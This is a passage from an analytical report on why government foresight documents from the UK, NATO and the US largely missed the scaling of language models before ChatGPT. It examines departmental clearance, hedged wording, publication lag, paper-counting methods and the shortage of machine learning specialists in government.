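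The labels did not protect the scan from ridicule. A reporter at The Register (2006), a technology news site, joked that the machines would get the vote without needing a robotic Emmeline Pankhurst, and mocked the scan's writers for consulting blogs and "leading thinkers". The roboticist Alan Winfield noted that the Financial Times had presented the scan as saying that robots will have rights. In *The Rights of Robot*, Winfield (2007) asked whether the scan was really a government document or a script for the cartoon Futurama, and put the chance of robot rights within 50 years at practically nil. According to The Guardian's *Forget robot rights, experts say, use them for public safety* (2007), scientists called the proposed debate "a distraction" and wanted the government to consult people about robots in the police, the army and the care of the elderly.

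Hedging reduced the penalty for discussing robot suffrage much less than it should have, because journalists left the hedge out. The episode involved the same government scanning programme that later officials inherited. But the penalty was some mockery and a fair complaint about priorities, and nobody has shown that officials drafting reports on AI more than a decade later remembered the episode. Robot suffrage is also a far more speculative idea than the continued improvement of a technology whose progress was being measured.

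### Clearance by twenty agencies

The best-documented case of clearance is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in October 2016. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The subcommittee that developed it had members from seven White House offices and twenty departments and agencies, from the Department of Defense to the Social Security Administration. A more senior committee then reviewed the text and "concurred with its contents".

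Clearance tends to raise the threshold because each reviewer has a different F. A sentence about mass unemployment worries the labour department, and one about autonomous weapons worries the defence department. If any reviewer can have a sentence removed, the most cautious one sets the threshold for everybody. Several mildly reluctant reviewers can also block a sentence that each of them would probably accept. If each of twenty agencies had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a sentence, it would get past all of them only 36% of the time. That figure is also illustrative, and it overstates the problem, since agencies influence one another and usually ask for softer wording before deletion. Readers can't tell from the published text what the reviewers changed.

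Intelligence agencies go further and define words of probability numerically. The US intelligence community's directive on analytic standards reserves "very unlikely" for chances of 5% to 20% and "very likely" for chances of 80% to 95%. The rule is sensible because readers otherwise attach quite different numbers to the same phrase. But when nobody can estimate a claim's probability, an author has to pick a range without good grounds or drop the claim.

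Such phrases can also make a serious possibility sound negligible. In their covering letter to the October report, President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. On the intelligence scale, that phrase would mean a 5 to 20 percent chance by 2036, which is more than enough to justify a contingency plan. They did not have to use that scale, however, and may have meant a smaller chance.

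The letter's view that human-level AI was very unlikely by 2036 is also hard to reconcile with Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose median forecast was a 50% chance by 2040. The National Science and Technology Council cited that forecast later in the same report but described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain. It relied instead on what it called a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

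### Why general AI was to have "little impact on current policy"

In its best-known judgement, the committee wrote that worries about a distant superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its reasoning is better than the phrase suggests. It argued that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term ones. In the model's terms, this means M was close to zero, because leaving out a warning that would not change anyone's actions does no harm.

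This argument is much weaker when applied to language models. A government that expected them to keep improving with more computing power would have had new reason to track the largest training runs and to tell the departments responsible for schools and courts about this expectation. The committee can't be blamed for this, because it was discussing superintelligence in 2016, but anyone who applied its conclusion to GPT-3 in 2020 was relying on an argument that no longer worked.

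Just before this judgement, the council noted that the loss of human control over machines had long been a subject of science fiction, and that statements by industry leaders had drawn attention to such fears. Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, drew the link to fiction more sharply, blaming literature, cinema and television for popular ideas about AI that were often "fanciful". They thought AI was "somewhat mundane" and would very likely remain so for the foreseeable future, with minor advances bringing practical benefits in particular areas, such as automatic translation, but no AI of general application. They expected that AGI would probably take decades, "or perhaps centuries".

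Their outlook covered 10 to 15 years, but the part about general application was wrong within five. They were right that slow changes can shift the balance of power, and that policymakers who think only about distant superintelligence may miss them. Scaling was one of these slow changes. Each increase in size made the models a little better at predicting text, and people could take an interest in that without imagining that machines would rebel. But anyone who extended the trend for twenty years had to describe machines that could do most kinds of work with language, and AGI was the term official authors had for such machines.

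Chatham House is independent of government, so departmental clearance cannot explain its caution. Clearance does not easily explain the two American reports of 2021 either, because the National Intelligence Council published only its own view, and the American AI commission, which put more general AI "decades away", was an independent body. So even the groups with the most freedom to speculate about AI left out scaling. Either the people involved did not believe scaling would go far, or they shared a professional reluctance to sound like science fiction, even when no reviewer required it. The documents alone cannot show which.

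The 2016 report also contains the best evidence that a cautious body could have handled the subject well. The National Science and Technology Council had asked researchers how officials could recognise that more general AI was approaching, and it published their answers:

- a single system that handles a wider range of less structured tasks
- a single method that does what previously took several
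- transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others

The council's example of transfer was an imagined model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn to translate Chinese into French, or write Russian poetry, much more quickly. GPT-3 arguably passed all three milestones in 2020. The council recommended that its subcommittee watch for such milestones and report regularly to senior officials. Nobody had to predict anything or defend a date, so F was close to zero. The administration changed three months later, and it is unclear whether anyone was still using the list when GPT-3 appeared.

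### What former officials and advisers have said

Some people suspected at the time that White House staff knew more than they wrote. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage in the White House's October report that likened AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the report should have compared AI to the evolution of the human brain, and guessed that the "very smart people" in the White House science office understood this but did not want to alarm the public.

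One of those people, the computer scientist Ed Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, has since explained his views, and they suggest the opposite. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, Felten called himself a "Singularity skeptic", like many computer scientists. The singularity is the supposed moment when machines that design better machines set off runaway progress. Felten argued that a literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and that almost nothing in nature or society grows like that. In a follow-up for Princeton CITP, he found it very plausible that designing machines would bring diminishing returns, as in chess, where each increase in computing power adds less skill, and he left it to believers to prove otherwise.

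Felten was writing around the start of 2018, after leaving the White House, when he had little reason to hide his opinions, so he probably believed what he had helped to write. But his argument was about runaway self-improvement, and it doesn't transfer well to language models. They became useful even though the scaling laws also describe diminishing returns, since halving the loss takes thousands of times as many parameters.

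Two accounts from Britain come closer to showing a gap between private belief and public statement. James Phillips, a former special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology, wrote in October 2023 that researchers thought superintelligence was closer than the public discussion suggested. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had advised both Downing Street and the White House. In May 2023 he told The Times that ministers favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). If Russell was right, some officials had given ministers warnings that the government had not yet shared with the public.

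That is nearly all the direct testimony, and it is weak. Hibbard was guessing from outside. Felten described his beliefs but not how his colleagues cleared the text. Phillips reported what researchers thought, and Russell described what civil servants had told ministers, apparently after ChatGPT's release. None of them described cutting the case for scaling from a foresight report before 2022 despite finding it credible. Official caution about AGI is well documented, but the claim that it suppressed a belief in scaling is an inference.

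### British papers before and after ChatGPT

By late 2023 British officials were writing freely about subjects that the earlier reports had avoided. The Government Office for Science's October 2023 report, *Future risks of frontier AI*, has a section on AGI. The experts consulted for it gave dates for AGI from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never arrive, and several people at leading laboratories thought some form of it possible within five to ten years. The report names scaling laws as a basis for predicting future abilities, and fairly describes the dispute between experts who thought more compute and data would be enough and those who expected scaling to reach its limits without new technical ideas. It also lists what could stop progress, including a shortage of computing power or of good training data.

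GO-Science's later *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five futures and scores each from 1 to 5 on AI capability. Two scored 5, and in one of these a system may have become too general to test for every use. Another, "AI Disappoints", scored 1. A reader could take either high or low capability seriously without deciding which to expect.

Officials may have written differently because the evidence had changed or because they now had permission. The evidence had grown. ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users within two months, GPT-4 could pass examinations, and early studies suggested that such tools made even skilled workers more productive. But much of the October paper's argument about scaling rested on work public by 2020, including the scaling laws and the transformer. In its timeline of AI, GO-Science dated the start of the "Big Model Era" to 2020, the year of GPT-3. In 2021, an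 author could have presented the dispute over scaling in much the same terms, though with fewer examples and less confidence.

The order of events in 2023 better fits the explanation that officials were waiting for permission to take the subject seriously. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) describes how ministers published a light-touch policy paper on AI in March, four months after ChatGPT, and began to brief journalists that they would take a harder line after some scientists had issued apocalyptic warnings. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023), and he gave a speech about "safe AI" on 12 June. The products had changed by March, but the government's tone changed in May and June, once prominent people had made the subject respectable.

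However, the Government Office for Science had begun its research in April, before the prime minister's public change of tone. Officials may have been responding to the technology, or ministers may have encouraged them in private. Officials may also have finally had an audience, since the government was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety that November. Being asked for a paper on advanced AI may matter more than being allowed to write one, because busy officials rarely produce long papers that no minister has requested.

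A stronger objection comes from the UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT. In it, officials wrote that the government took "seriously" the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. They granted that AGI might seem like science fiction but denied that only people on the fringes of the field worried about it. They also promised to monitor AI progress more precisely and to work with security officials and researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. The strategy passed government clearance, so in Britain at least there was no general ban on the subject.

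The 2021 passage did not explain how AI might get from its existing state to AGI. It treated AGI as a distant danger to be taken seriously, whereas the 2023 paper described models improving with size and discussed how far that would go. Being allowed to mention AGI evidently did not lead officials to write about scaling.

Officials in 2023 also used several devices that lower F, none of which depended on ChatGPT. They marked *Future risks of frontier AI* as not a statement of government policy. They attributed claims to experts, pointed out that many people who predicted imminent AGI had a commercial interest in it, and admitted that many of their references were preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed. They called it "almost certain" that the models would get more capable over the next few years, provided developers still had the data, computing power, funding and skills. They said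 only that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, and added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The scenarios were "policy off", meaning they described no government action that ministers might have to defend.

### What caution kept out

Caution also spared governments some embarrassing mistakes, and officials who knew the record of past forecasts had good reason to discount confident new ones. The National Science and Technology Council supported its scepticism with a list of past failures. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about 20 years away. Another study found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss.

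This record of forecasting is biased, however, because critics can find failed predictions in print but can't usually find any document about the possibilities that everyone wrongly ignored. It therefore makes caution look more successful than it was.

Self-driving cars are the best recent example in support of caution. The Stanford panel of September 2016 expected them to become commonplace soon. A month later, the council discussed them for several pages without predicting when they would be in general use. Americans were then driving about 100 million miles for every road death, and the council called matching that record a "formidable challenge" for machines, which would have to handle a great many rare situations. Cummings and colleagues also considered the obstacles very large. They were writing after a Tesla in self-driving mode hit a truck in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, and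 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

The council was cautious about self-driving dates, but it still discussed the technology and reported a proposal to spend $3.9 billion on automated and connected vehicles. An author in 2021 could have treated language models the same way, describing the trend and listing the obstacles without giving a date. The self-driving case therefore supports omitting a timetable, but it is a weak reason to leave out language models altogether.

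Governments also warned of some unlikely events. Brozus notes that official risk assessments before COVID-19 often included the worldwide spread of a virus. If a severe pandemic had, for illustration, a 2% chance of starting in any given year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 33%. That is far below the 90% threshold of a drafter who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, so officials who included pandemics evidently used a lower threshold.

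A general dislike of alarming or improbable claims therefore cannot explain why officials neglected language models. Officials took pandemics seriously, probably because pandemics had happened before and health ministries were responsible for them. Plagues are also a common subject of films, so an association with fiction cannot by itself make a subject disreputable. Language models had no historical precedent and no ministry responsible for them, and their measured trend counted for less with people used to reasoning from past events.

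Even the warnings about pandemics produced little preparation. Brozus attributes this to everyday politics, where it is hard to build a majority for expensive protection against something that may not happen for decades. Much the same may be true of AGI now that officials discuss it openly. *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), a magazine column on the British government's AI policy, includes the remark that a government that really believed AGI was coming would treat it "like a national emergency".

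## Literature reviews that lagged behind the research

A foresight team that relies on literature reviews learns about new research late. Peer review may take months, and more time passes before a survey article covers the paper. After the team stops collecting evidence, it still has to draft, clear and publish its report, which adds further delay.

Hard figures exist for only some of these steps. If journal review takes six months, a survey article follows a year later, and the foresight team needs another year, the total is 30 months. The first two figures are assumptions, but the third is close to what NATO's team needed in 2020. At that pace, the scaling-law paper of January 2020 would have reached a government report in July 2022, and GPT-3 would have reached one in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

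A team could have avoided the first 18 months of the lag by reading the papers directly. If it had insisted on peer review, it would have had to wait until December 2020 for the GPT-3 paper, which Brown and colleagues presented at a peer-reviewed conference, and longer for the scaling laws, which Kaplan and colleagues never published in a journal.

### Three production schedules

| | UK report | NATO report | US report |
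| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work under way by | Early 2016 | 2018 | About early 2018 |
| Published | October 2018 | March 2020 | March 2021 |
| Late evidence included | Document of 9 July 2018 | Article of 24 March 2020 | The COVID-19 pandemic |
| Scaling-law paper | 15 months after publication | 2 months before publication | 14 months before publication |
| GPT-3 | 19 months after publication | 2 months after publication | 10 months before publication |

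The British schedule is the best documented. In a press release of 15 October 2018, *Defence Secretary to launch report warning of future threats to UK*, UK Ministry of Defence officials said the ministry's think tank had worked on *Global Strategic Trends* for two years. The report's introduction dates the start to early 2016, which implies more than two and a half years. The team reviewed earlier editions, searched the literature and ran an online survey. A workshop then chose 39 topics, and the team added only three more during the research. The team then commissioned papers, tested its findings with partners in more than 40 countries, had colleagues look for errors, and merged the topics into chapters.

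Norman's *Global Strategic Trends Programme*, a set of slides apparently from 2016, shows a planned launch in summer 2018. The report came out only a few months after that, so most of the delay was planned. The slides also include a map of statements apparently taken from the fourth edition, of 2010, many with apparent references to the first or third. One statement, that sophisticated translation devices would probably become widely available, seems to go back to the third edition, although the team was preparing the sixth when the slides were made. Reusing old statements is sensible for trends that continue, but some of a report's content may then be much older than its latest round of research.

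For their NATO report, Reding and Eaton relied heavily on nearly 100 technology watch cards, which are short assessments by NATO's scientific panels. The cards were current as of February 2019, 13 months before publication. Reding and Eaton also used two workshops from 2018 and a list of technologies that defence ministers had approved in October 2019. But their bibliography includes an article about Russian military thought from 24 March 2020, so they were still adding sources in the last days before publication.

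The American schedule is known less precisely. In its acknowledgements, ODNI thanked scholars for their support "throughout three years of research", which puts the start around early 2018, a year before GPT-2. The acknowledgements give no cut-off date for evidence, but the National Intelligence Council was evidently still revising its thinking in 2020. Its web page for the report, *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, describes COVID-19 as having shaken long-held assumptions and created new uncertainties, including about technology.

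### Recent sources, mostly second-hand

If old literature were the problem, the reports' sources should be old. This can be checked for Reding and Eaton's AI appendix, which ends with a list of 23 different references. Each reference is counted once, dated by the year printed in the bibliography, and classified as a preprint if researchers had posted it online without journal publication.

The median publication year is 2019, so the typical source was about a year old when the report appeared. Two of the years printed in the bibliography are evidently wrong (it dates a 2018 European statement to 2005, for example), but correcting them does not change the median. None of the 23 sources is a preprint. Fourteen are reports or chapters from governments, think tanks, learned societies and similar bodies, seven are articles from magazines, news sites and blogs, one is a journal article, and one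 is an encyclopedia chapter.

The appendix text does cite one preprint missing from the closing list, a 2019 review of ways to fool machine learning systems. Two more appear earlier in the report, and one of them, on combining military data with deep learning, dates from January 2020, the same month as the scaling-law paper. Three of the 252 works cited up to the end of the AI appendix are preprints, or about 1%. Its writers were clearly willing to use preprints, even very recent ones, but they learned about AI mostly from secondary sources.

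Press coverage could mislead even when it was new. Reding and Eaton saw early indications that AI research was "reaching a plateau" and noted concerns about another "AI winter", a period of slow growth and disappointment. They cited two press articles, one from 2017 and one from 2019 in which Facebook's head of AI was reported as saying that development was starting to slow down. The 2019 article came out after GPT-2 but gave readers the opposite impression of where the field was going. A faster literature review would have found more articles like it, so Reding and Eaton needed a different kind of source, such as the papers that reported the measurements.

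The British list of commissioned papers is similar in age. Of its 73 papers, 61 date from 2017, the year before publication. Only one, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, has artificial intelligence in its title, though another covers automation. The Met Office alone wrote nine on climate. Titles are only a rough guide to contents, and neither GPT-2 nor the scaling laws existed in 2017. Still, a team that depends on commissioned papers for its evidence has to choose the right subjects a year or more in advance.

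ODNI's acknowledgements credit people and institutions instead of documents, so they do not allow a comparable count.

### What 30 months cost

Delay matters more for something that grows quickly. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

G = 2^(L/d)

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the compute used to train notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months since around 2010. At that rate, compute grows 32-fold in 30 months, so a report based on evidence 30 months old would describe systems trained with about 3% of the compute in use when the report was published.

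The factor depends strongly on the doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for the very largest models grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months, which reduces the factor to 8. OpenAI's earlier estimate of three and a half months raises it to about 380.

The same delay would hardly affect a population forecast. In its 2018 report, the UK Ministry of Defence expected the world's population to grow by about 2.1 billion, to 9.8 billion, by 2050. That is an average increase of roughly 0.75% a year, or less than 2% over 30 months. A production schedule of two or three years is therefore adequate for demography, and checking the findings in 40 countries is probably worth the wait, but the teams used much the same schedule for AI.

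Under the 2020 scaling law, whose exponent for compute was 0.050, a 32-fold increase in compute would cut a model's loss by a factor of 32^0.050, or about 1.19, which is a reduction of 16%. A reader could easily dismiss that as minor, even though individual skills can change much faster than the average loss, as GPT-3's sudden success at three-digit addition had shown.

The lag also grows after publication, because people keep using a report until the next edition appears. When NATO launched the 2020 report, it said the report would guide research in the alliance, and the replacement appeared only in March 2023. Anyone who consulted the old edition in February 2023 was relying partly on watch cards from four years earlier, a 256-fold gap at a six-month doubling time.

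Authors could easily have reduced the effect of this lag by reporting growth rates, which can stay useful for years, whereas a figure for the size of the largest model goes out of date within months. An author who wrote in 2019 that training compute was doubling every six months, and that nobody knew when this would stop, would have given readers in 2021 a way to update the report themselves. OpenAI had published its estimate of the growth rate in May 2018, two months before the date of the latest document in the table's British column. The estimate was not specific to language models, and a sensible team might have doubted that such growth could last. But it was available even to a team working well behind the latest research, so delay alone cannot explain why authors described AI's current abilities and not how quickly its inputs were growing.

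### Why counting papers missed the trend

Foresight teams often use counts to decide what deserves attention. The British team's literature review ranked future-related topics by the number of publications since the previous edition in 2014. This method requires no technical judgement and is a reasonable way to find out what interests many people, but it is poorly suited to finding a trend that a few companies are driving.

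Suppose a team collects 20,000 AI papers from one year and ranks topics by number of papers. Five papers report that language models improve predictably with scale, and 200 apply an established method to a particular kind of medical image. The medical topic scores 40 times higher, even though one of the five scaling papers may change what every other group in the field does next.

The bias is worse for expensive research. Thousands of groups could afford to apply an existing method to new images, but very few could afford to train a model the size of GPT-3. The growing cost made scaling strategically important, but it also kept the number of papers low. The number of papers that used the largest models might even have fallen as the models grew.

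Patents would have helped even less. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, so one filed on the day of the GPT-3 paper would have become public in November 2021, eight months after *Global Trends 2040*. Patents also protect inventions, and OpenAI made GPT-3 mostly by scaling up GPT-2.

Reding and Eaton smoothed the Google search figures behind their attention ratings with a 12-month moving average, which removes random jumps but delays the signal by about five and a half months. They also tracked broad terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "big data", in which a surge of interest in language models would have been hard to see.

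The compute used for the largest models grew steadily, as did their size and cost. A team could have tracked all three in a table with one row for each major model. Someone would have had to decide that the table was worth keeping, because searching for popular topics would not have given anyone the idea.

### STEAM and AI-assisted scanning

NATO has since changed how it reviews the literature. *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) describes the Science & Technology Ecosystem Analysis Model (STEAM), which the alliance's chief scientist's office and its communications agency built. STEAM analyses a growing collection of millions of English-language journal articles, preprints and abstracts, partly with AI. The team also assessed more than 4,000 other documents and surveyed NATO's network of scientists. The report's watch cards were current as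 of October 2022, five months before publication, compared with 13 months in 2020. If compute doubles every six months, the shorter gap reduces the growth a report misses before publication from about 4.5-fold to 1.8-fold.

STEAM fills the most obvious gap in the 2020 report because it covers preprints, and so can include the scaling-law paper within days. It might still not have drawn attention to that paper, because a search of millions of documents for growing topics favours subjects that many people write about. Reding and colleagues call the system a work in progress whose results are "more indicative than definitive". They planned to add patents and work in other languages. The work in other languages should help with Chinese research, but patents would have done little to help identify scaling.

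STEAM's reports are not a fair test of whether it could have spotted language models early, because the first came out four months after ChatGPT, when the models were already widely known. A better test would be to give the system only documents from before February 2020 and see how highly it ranks the scaling-law paper.

Other foresight teams have begun to use AI for this work. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, draws on the views of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. They valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive and labour-intensive tasks. Many doubted the quality of its output, because it made up facts and, in their view, relied on existing knowledge and was poor at anticipating the future. These are opinions of the tools available by 2025, not measurements, and the models have improved a great deal since.

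Even a perfect reading tool would not shorten the workshops, drafting or clearance. If it saved five of the 30 months, the growth in compute that the report misses would fall from 32-fold to about 18-fold. The larger gain may come from reading different sources, since a team that can summarise a technical preprint in minutes has less reason to wait for a survey article or a magazine's account. Used carelessly, though, the tool could reduce 10,000 papers to the prevailing opinion and omit the five that disagree.

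### Reports that had the evidence in time

The British report could not have covered the scaling laws, because it came out 15 months before they were published. Timing also explains most of their omission from Reding and Eaton's report. Reding and Eaton added other sources in their last two months of work and could have added the scaling-law paper, but they would have had to recognise its importance before most specialists did and before GPT-3 existed.

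Delay explains very little of why the American AI commission's research outlook gave scaling almost no weight. The commission cited the GPT-3 paper within eight months of its release, so a public body could evidently get a preprint into an official document fairly quickly.

The commission may have settled its view of AI research before the summer of 2020, in which case GPT-3 arrived in time to be cited as an example but too late to change that view. Adding a footnote to a report is easy, but its outline, list of topics and main conclusions are much harder to change once people have agreed on them. The British team added three topics to its original 39, and NATO's team added one technology to the seven that ministers had approved. The commission's published text fits this explanation, but there is no record of when it settled its list of research frontiers.

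The same could be true of *Global Trends 2040*, since about two of its three years of research had passed before GPT-3 appeared. But the pandemic began at almost the same time, and the council covered it in the report. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because everyone on the council lived through the pandemic and didn't need a literature review to notice it. Still, the schedule evidently allowed for major revisions in 2020 when the council thought an event was important enough.

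## Too few machine learning specialists inside government

Governments may also have neglected scaling because they employed very few people with the expertise to notice that language models improve steadily as developers spend more on them, and to see why that matters. This shortage of specialists is well documented, but it is less clear whether it caused the neglect. The American AI commission had several AI researchers among its members and still left larger models off its list of research frontiers.

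### One specialist and the GPT-3 paper

If a foresight team had borrowed a machine learning specialist for a few weeks in the summer of 2020, the specialist would have read the GPT-3 paper itself instead of an article about it. Brown and colleagues had trained models of eight sizes, and the specialist would have paid less attention to the best score than to how scores changed with size.

The specialist could then have tested the model. OpenAI was already selling access to several sizes of it, though customers had to apply. Trying each size on fifty tasks from a ministry's work, such as summarising a consultation response or drafting a reply to a member of the public, would have given a rough idea of whether the larger versions did better.

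Extending the scaling trend beyond GPT-3 would have taken an afternoon. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million to $12 million, according to *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a paper by the AI Council, whose outside experts advised the British government. At the same price per operation, a model with a hundred times the compute would have cost $500 million to $1.2 billion. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, so the largest companies could afford this. Under the 2020 scaling law, the extra compute would reduce the loss by about 21%, because the loss falls by a factor of 100^0.050, or about 1.26.

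A careful specialist would also have warned a minister that developers could afford to use much more compute, and that the published scaling laws might not hold across the whole increase. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop-days, already within the range where Kaplan and colleagues thought their laws might fail. The specialist would have advised checking again when the next large model appeared.

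Officials also had to decide which outside expert to believe, and without technical training they had little to judge by except seniority and confidence. A specialist could have asked a sceptical professor what a larger model would have to do to prove the professor wrong, and then checked whether GPT-3 had done it. The specialist could have done this without believing that scaling would lead to AGI.

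### Twenty graduates in six years

Governments had few machine learning specialists to draw on. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* found that 0.7% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into government in 2021, compared with 65.4% into industry and 28.2% into academia. The government share had hardly changed in five years. The underlying chart implies that 0.7% meant two people. From 2016 to 2021, it shows about 20 going into government, 406 into academia and 940 into industry.

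These figures understate the supply because they cover only people with new doctorates and leave out contractors, master's graduates and anyone who joined government later. A doctorate in AI was also not essential, since Jared Kaplan came to the subject from theoretical physics. But the 20 recruits were spread across every kind of government work, and few can have worked in or with a foresight team.

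More recruits would not necessarily have meant more confidence in scaling, since most language researchers still doubted in 2022 that it would be enough.

The American commission (NSCAI) made the shortage one of its main themes. *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of its final report, described an "alarming talent deficit" in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The commission blamed low pay, cumbersome hiring and slow security clearances, but thought the biggest obstacle was that technical staff struggled to do meaningful work with modern tools. In its January 2021 draft, it said it had found no gap in agencies' legal powers to hire such people. GAO, Congress's audit office, had listed gaps in scientific and technical skills as a high risk to the federal government since 2001.

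NSCAI also rejected the idea that agencies could rely on contractors for expertise, an idea it had heard from government leaders but not from industry. Contractors have good reason to fulfil their contract but little reason to tell the customer that the requirements are poorly thought out. The same problem applies to foresight. A consultant commissioned to write about AI and truck drivers will probably deliver a paper about truck drivers, even if language models matter more.

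Even so, the commission wanted specialists mostly for other purposes. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called the shortage of people the greatest obstacle to "buying, building, and fielding" AI for national security. In the draft, the commission also asked for more technically skilled intelligence analysts to assess what adversaries could do. The government might have filled all these posts and still had nobody following OpenAI's research.

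No comparable figures appear to exist for Britain's advisory bodies. The AI Council was a committee of people from outside government who had other jobs. The subgroup that wrote its 2023 paper had five members, including Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

### A proposal to measure AI

Governments received detailed advice on this problem fifteen months before ChatGPT's release. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI progress themselves, as they already measured inflation and traffic. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge, and Jack Clark had co-written the GPT-3 paper before helping to found the AI company Anthropic.

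They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time. They considered existing methods, such as calling experts together, "too ad-hoc and slow". Officials could instead track scores on standard tests, count papers, and read individual papers to work out how much compute each system had needed and roughly what it had cost.

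Whittlestone and Clark also made the argument about scaling that the foresight reports lacked. They wrote that the scaling laws roughly indicated what future systems would be able to do, and compared them to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips that had helped policymakers plan. More compute gave a language model more potential for both benefit and harm. A government that watched where companies were using large amounts of compute could therefore learn early who was likely to release a powerful system.

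Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of this measurement work in-house, or at least control it. Officials could then choose measures that suited their decisions and build up a staff able to advise other departments. Outside researchers could still do some of the technical work. Whittlestone and Clark warned that a measurement team might fail because it had no connection to policymakers, so they recommended starting with small projects that met an existing policy need.

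That was sensible advice for getting a new team accepted, but a team that measures only what policymakers already worry about will miss what they have not thought of. Most of the paper's own examples concern facial recognition, other computer vision and robots. Of its eight suggested pilot projects, only the one on who controls talent, data and computing power would have led a team directly to the growth of language models.

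The British government was slow to adopt the idea. Its *National AI Strategy*, published a month after the paper, promised more precise monitoring of AI progress, but there is no public sign that a government team tested large language models before 2023. Whittlestone and Clark had discussed drafts with Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council, and Matt Clifford, who later helped organise Britain's AI safety summit. People close to government therefore knew of the idea, but there is no evidence that the paper led to the later institutions.

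Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap between what companies knew and what officials knew would grow until some product came as an unpleasant surprise and lawmakers responded in a hurry. Such a surprise did come, though it is more a matter of opinion whether lawmakers responded in a hurry.

### The AI Council's memo of December 2022

The AI Council briefed ministers on large language models in December 2022, within about a month of ChatGPT's release but 31 months after GPT-3 and 16 months after the Stanford-led report that called such models a paradigm shift. The council recommended building national capability and asking industry and academia what form this should take. It consulted researchers and others in March 2023 and produced its longer paper in April, after the government had announced a taskforce on the subject.

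The paper is good on substance. The AI Council explained that these models were more general-purpose than earlier AI, that people could use them without special skills, and that some of their abilities seemed to appear only at very large scale. It asked for a "proving ground" where government could test models before using them, and warned of a technology gap that would become harder to close. Most of this had been true for at least a year, and the main change since 2021 was that millions of people were using such a system.

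The council's members could have written much of the paper in 2021, and some may have said similar things to officials in private. But a part-time committee tends to advise on whatever ministers are asking about, and few ministers were asking about language models in 2021. Permanent staff assigned to follow the research would have had less need to wait for a request.

### Five AI researchers on one commission

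The American commission, NSCAI, is the hardest case to explain by a shortage of experts. Its fifteen members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive; and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google. According to NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, at least five others had made their careers in AI research or led research groups.

| Commissioner | Employer | Main work on AI |
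| --- | --- | --- |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Scheduling and autonomy for space missions |
| Kenneth Ford | Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | AI designed around people |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | AI in complex real-world settings |
| William Mark | SRI International | Speech, vision and virtual assistants |
| Andrew Moore | Google | Learning from very large data sets, robotics |

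That is a third of the commission, a far larger share than among the contributors to *Global Trends 2040*. If general expertise in AI were enough, the commission should have done much better than the council on scaling. It cited GPT-3, but it gave larger models no more space in its research outlook than the council had.

One could reply that the commissioners had the wrong kind of expertise. None of their biographies mentions training large language models. They knew how to build useful products, run data centres and design systems that work alongside people. The commission also tended to cite work from its members' own fields. At least three of the six papers its draft cites on human-machine teaming came from Horvitz or colleagues at Microsoft. Elsewhere, the draft cites Ford on human-centred AI.

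The clearest example is a line that NSCAI quoted from a 2019 article by Moore, who wrote that the question about AI was "no longer how this technology works" but what it could do for its users. That was good advice for a company deciding whether to adopt existing tools, but poor guidance on language models in 2021, when even their developers did not know what the next one would be able to do.

But two of the commissioners, Horvitz and Moore, could have asked colleagues about scaling. Horvitz was chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, supplied the computing power for GPT-3 and licensed the model in September 2020. Moore ran AI for the cloud business of Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer. Schmidt and Work wrote that the need for computing power and data was "soaring at the cutting edge", and worried that only a few big companies and powerful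 states could make the biggest breakthroughs. The commission had noticed that AI's inputs were growing but did not ask how much better the models would get.

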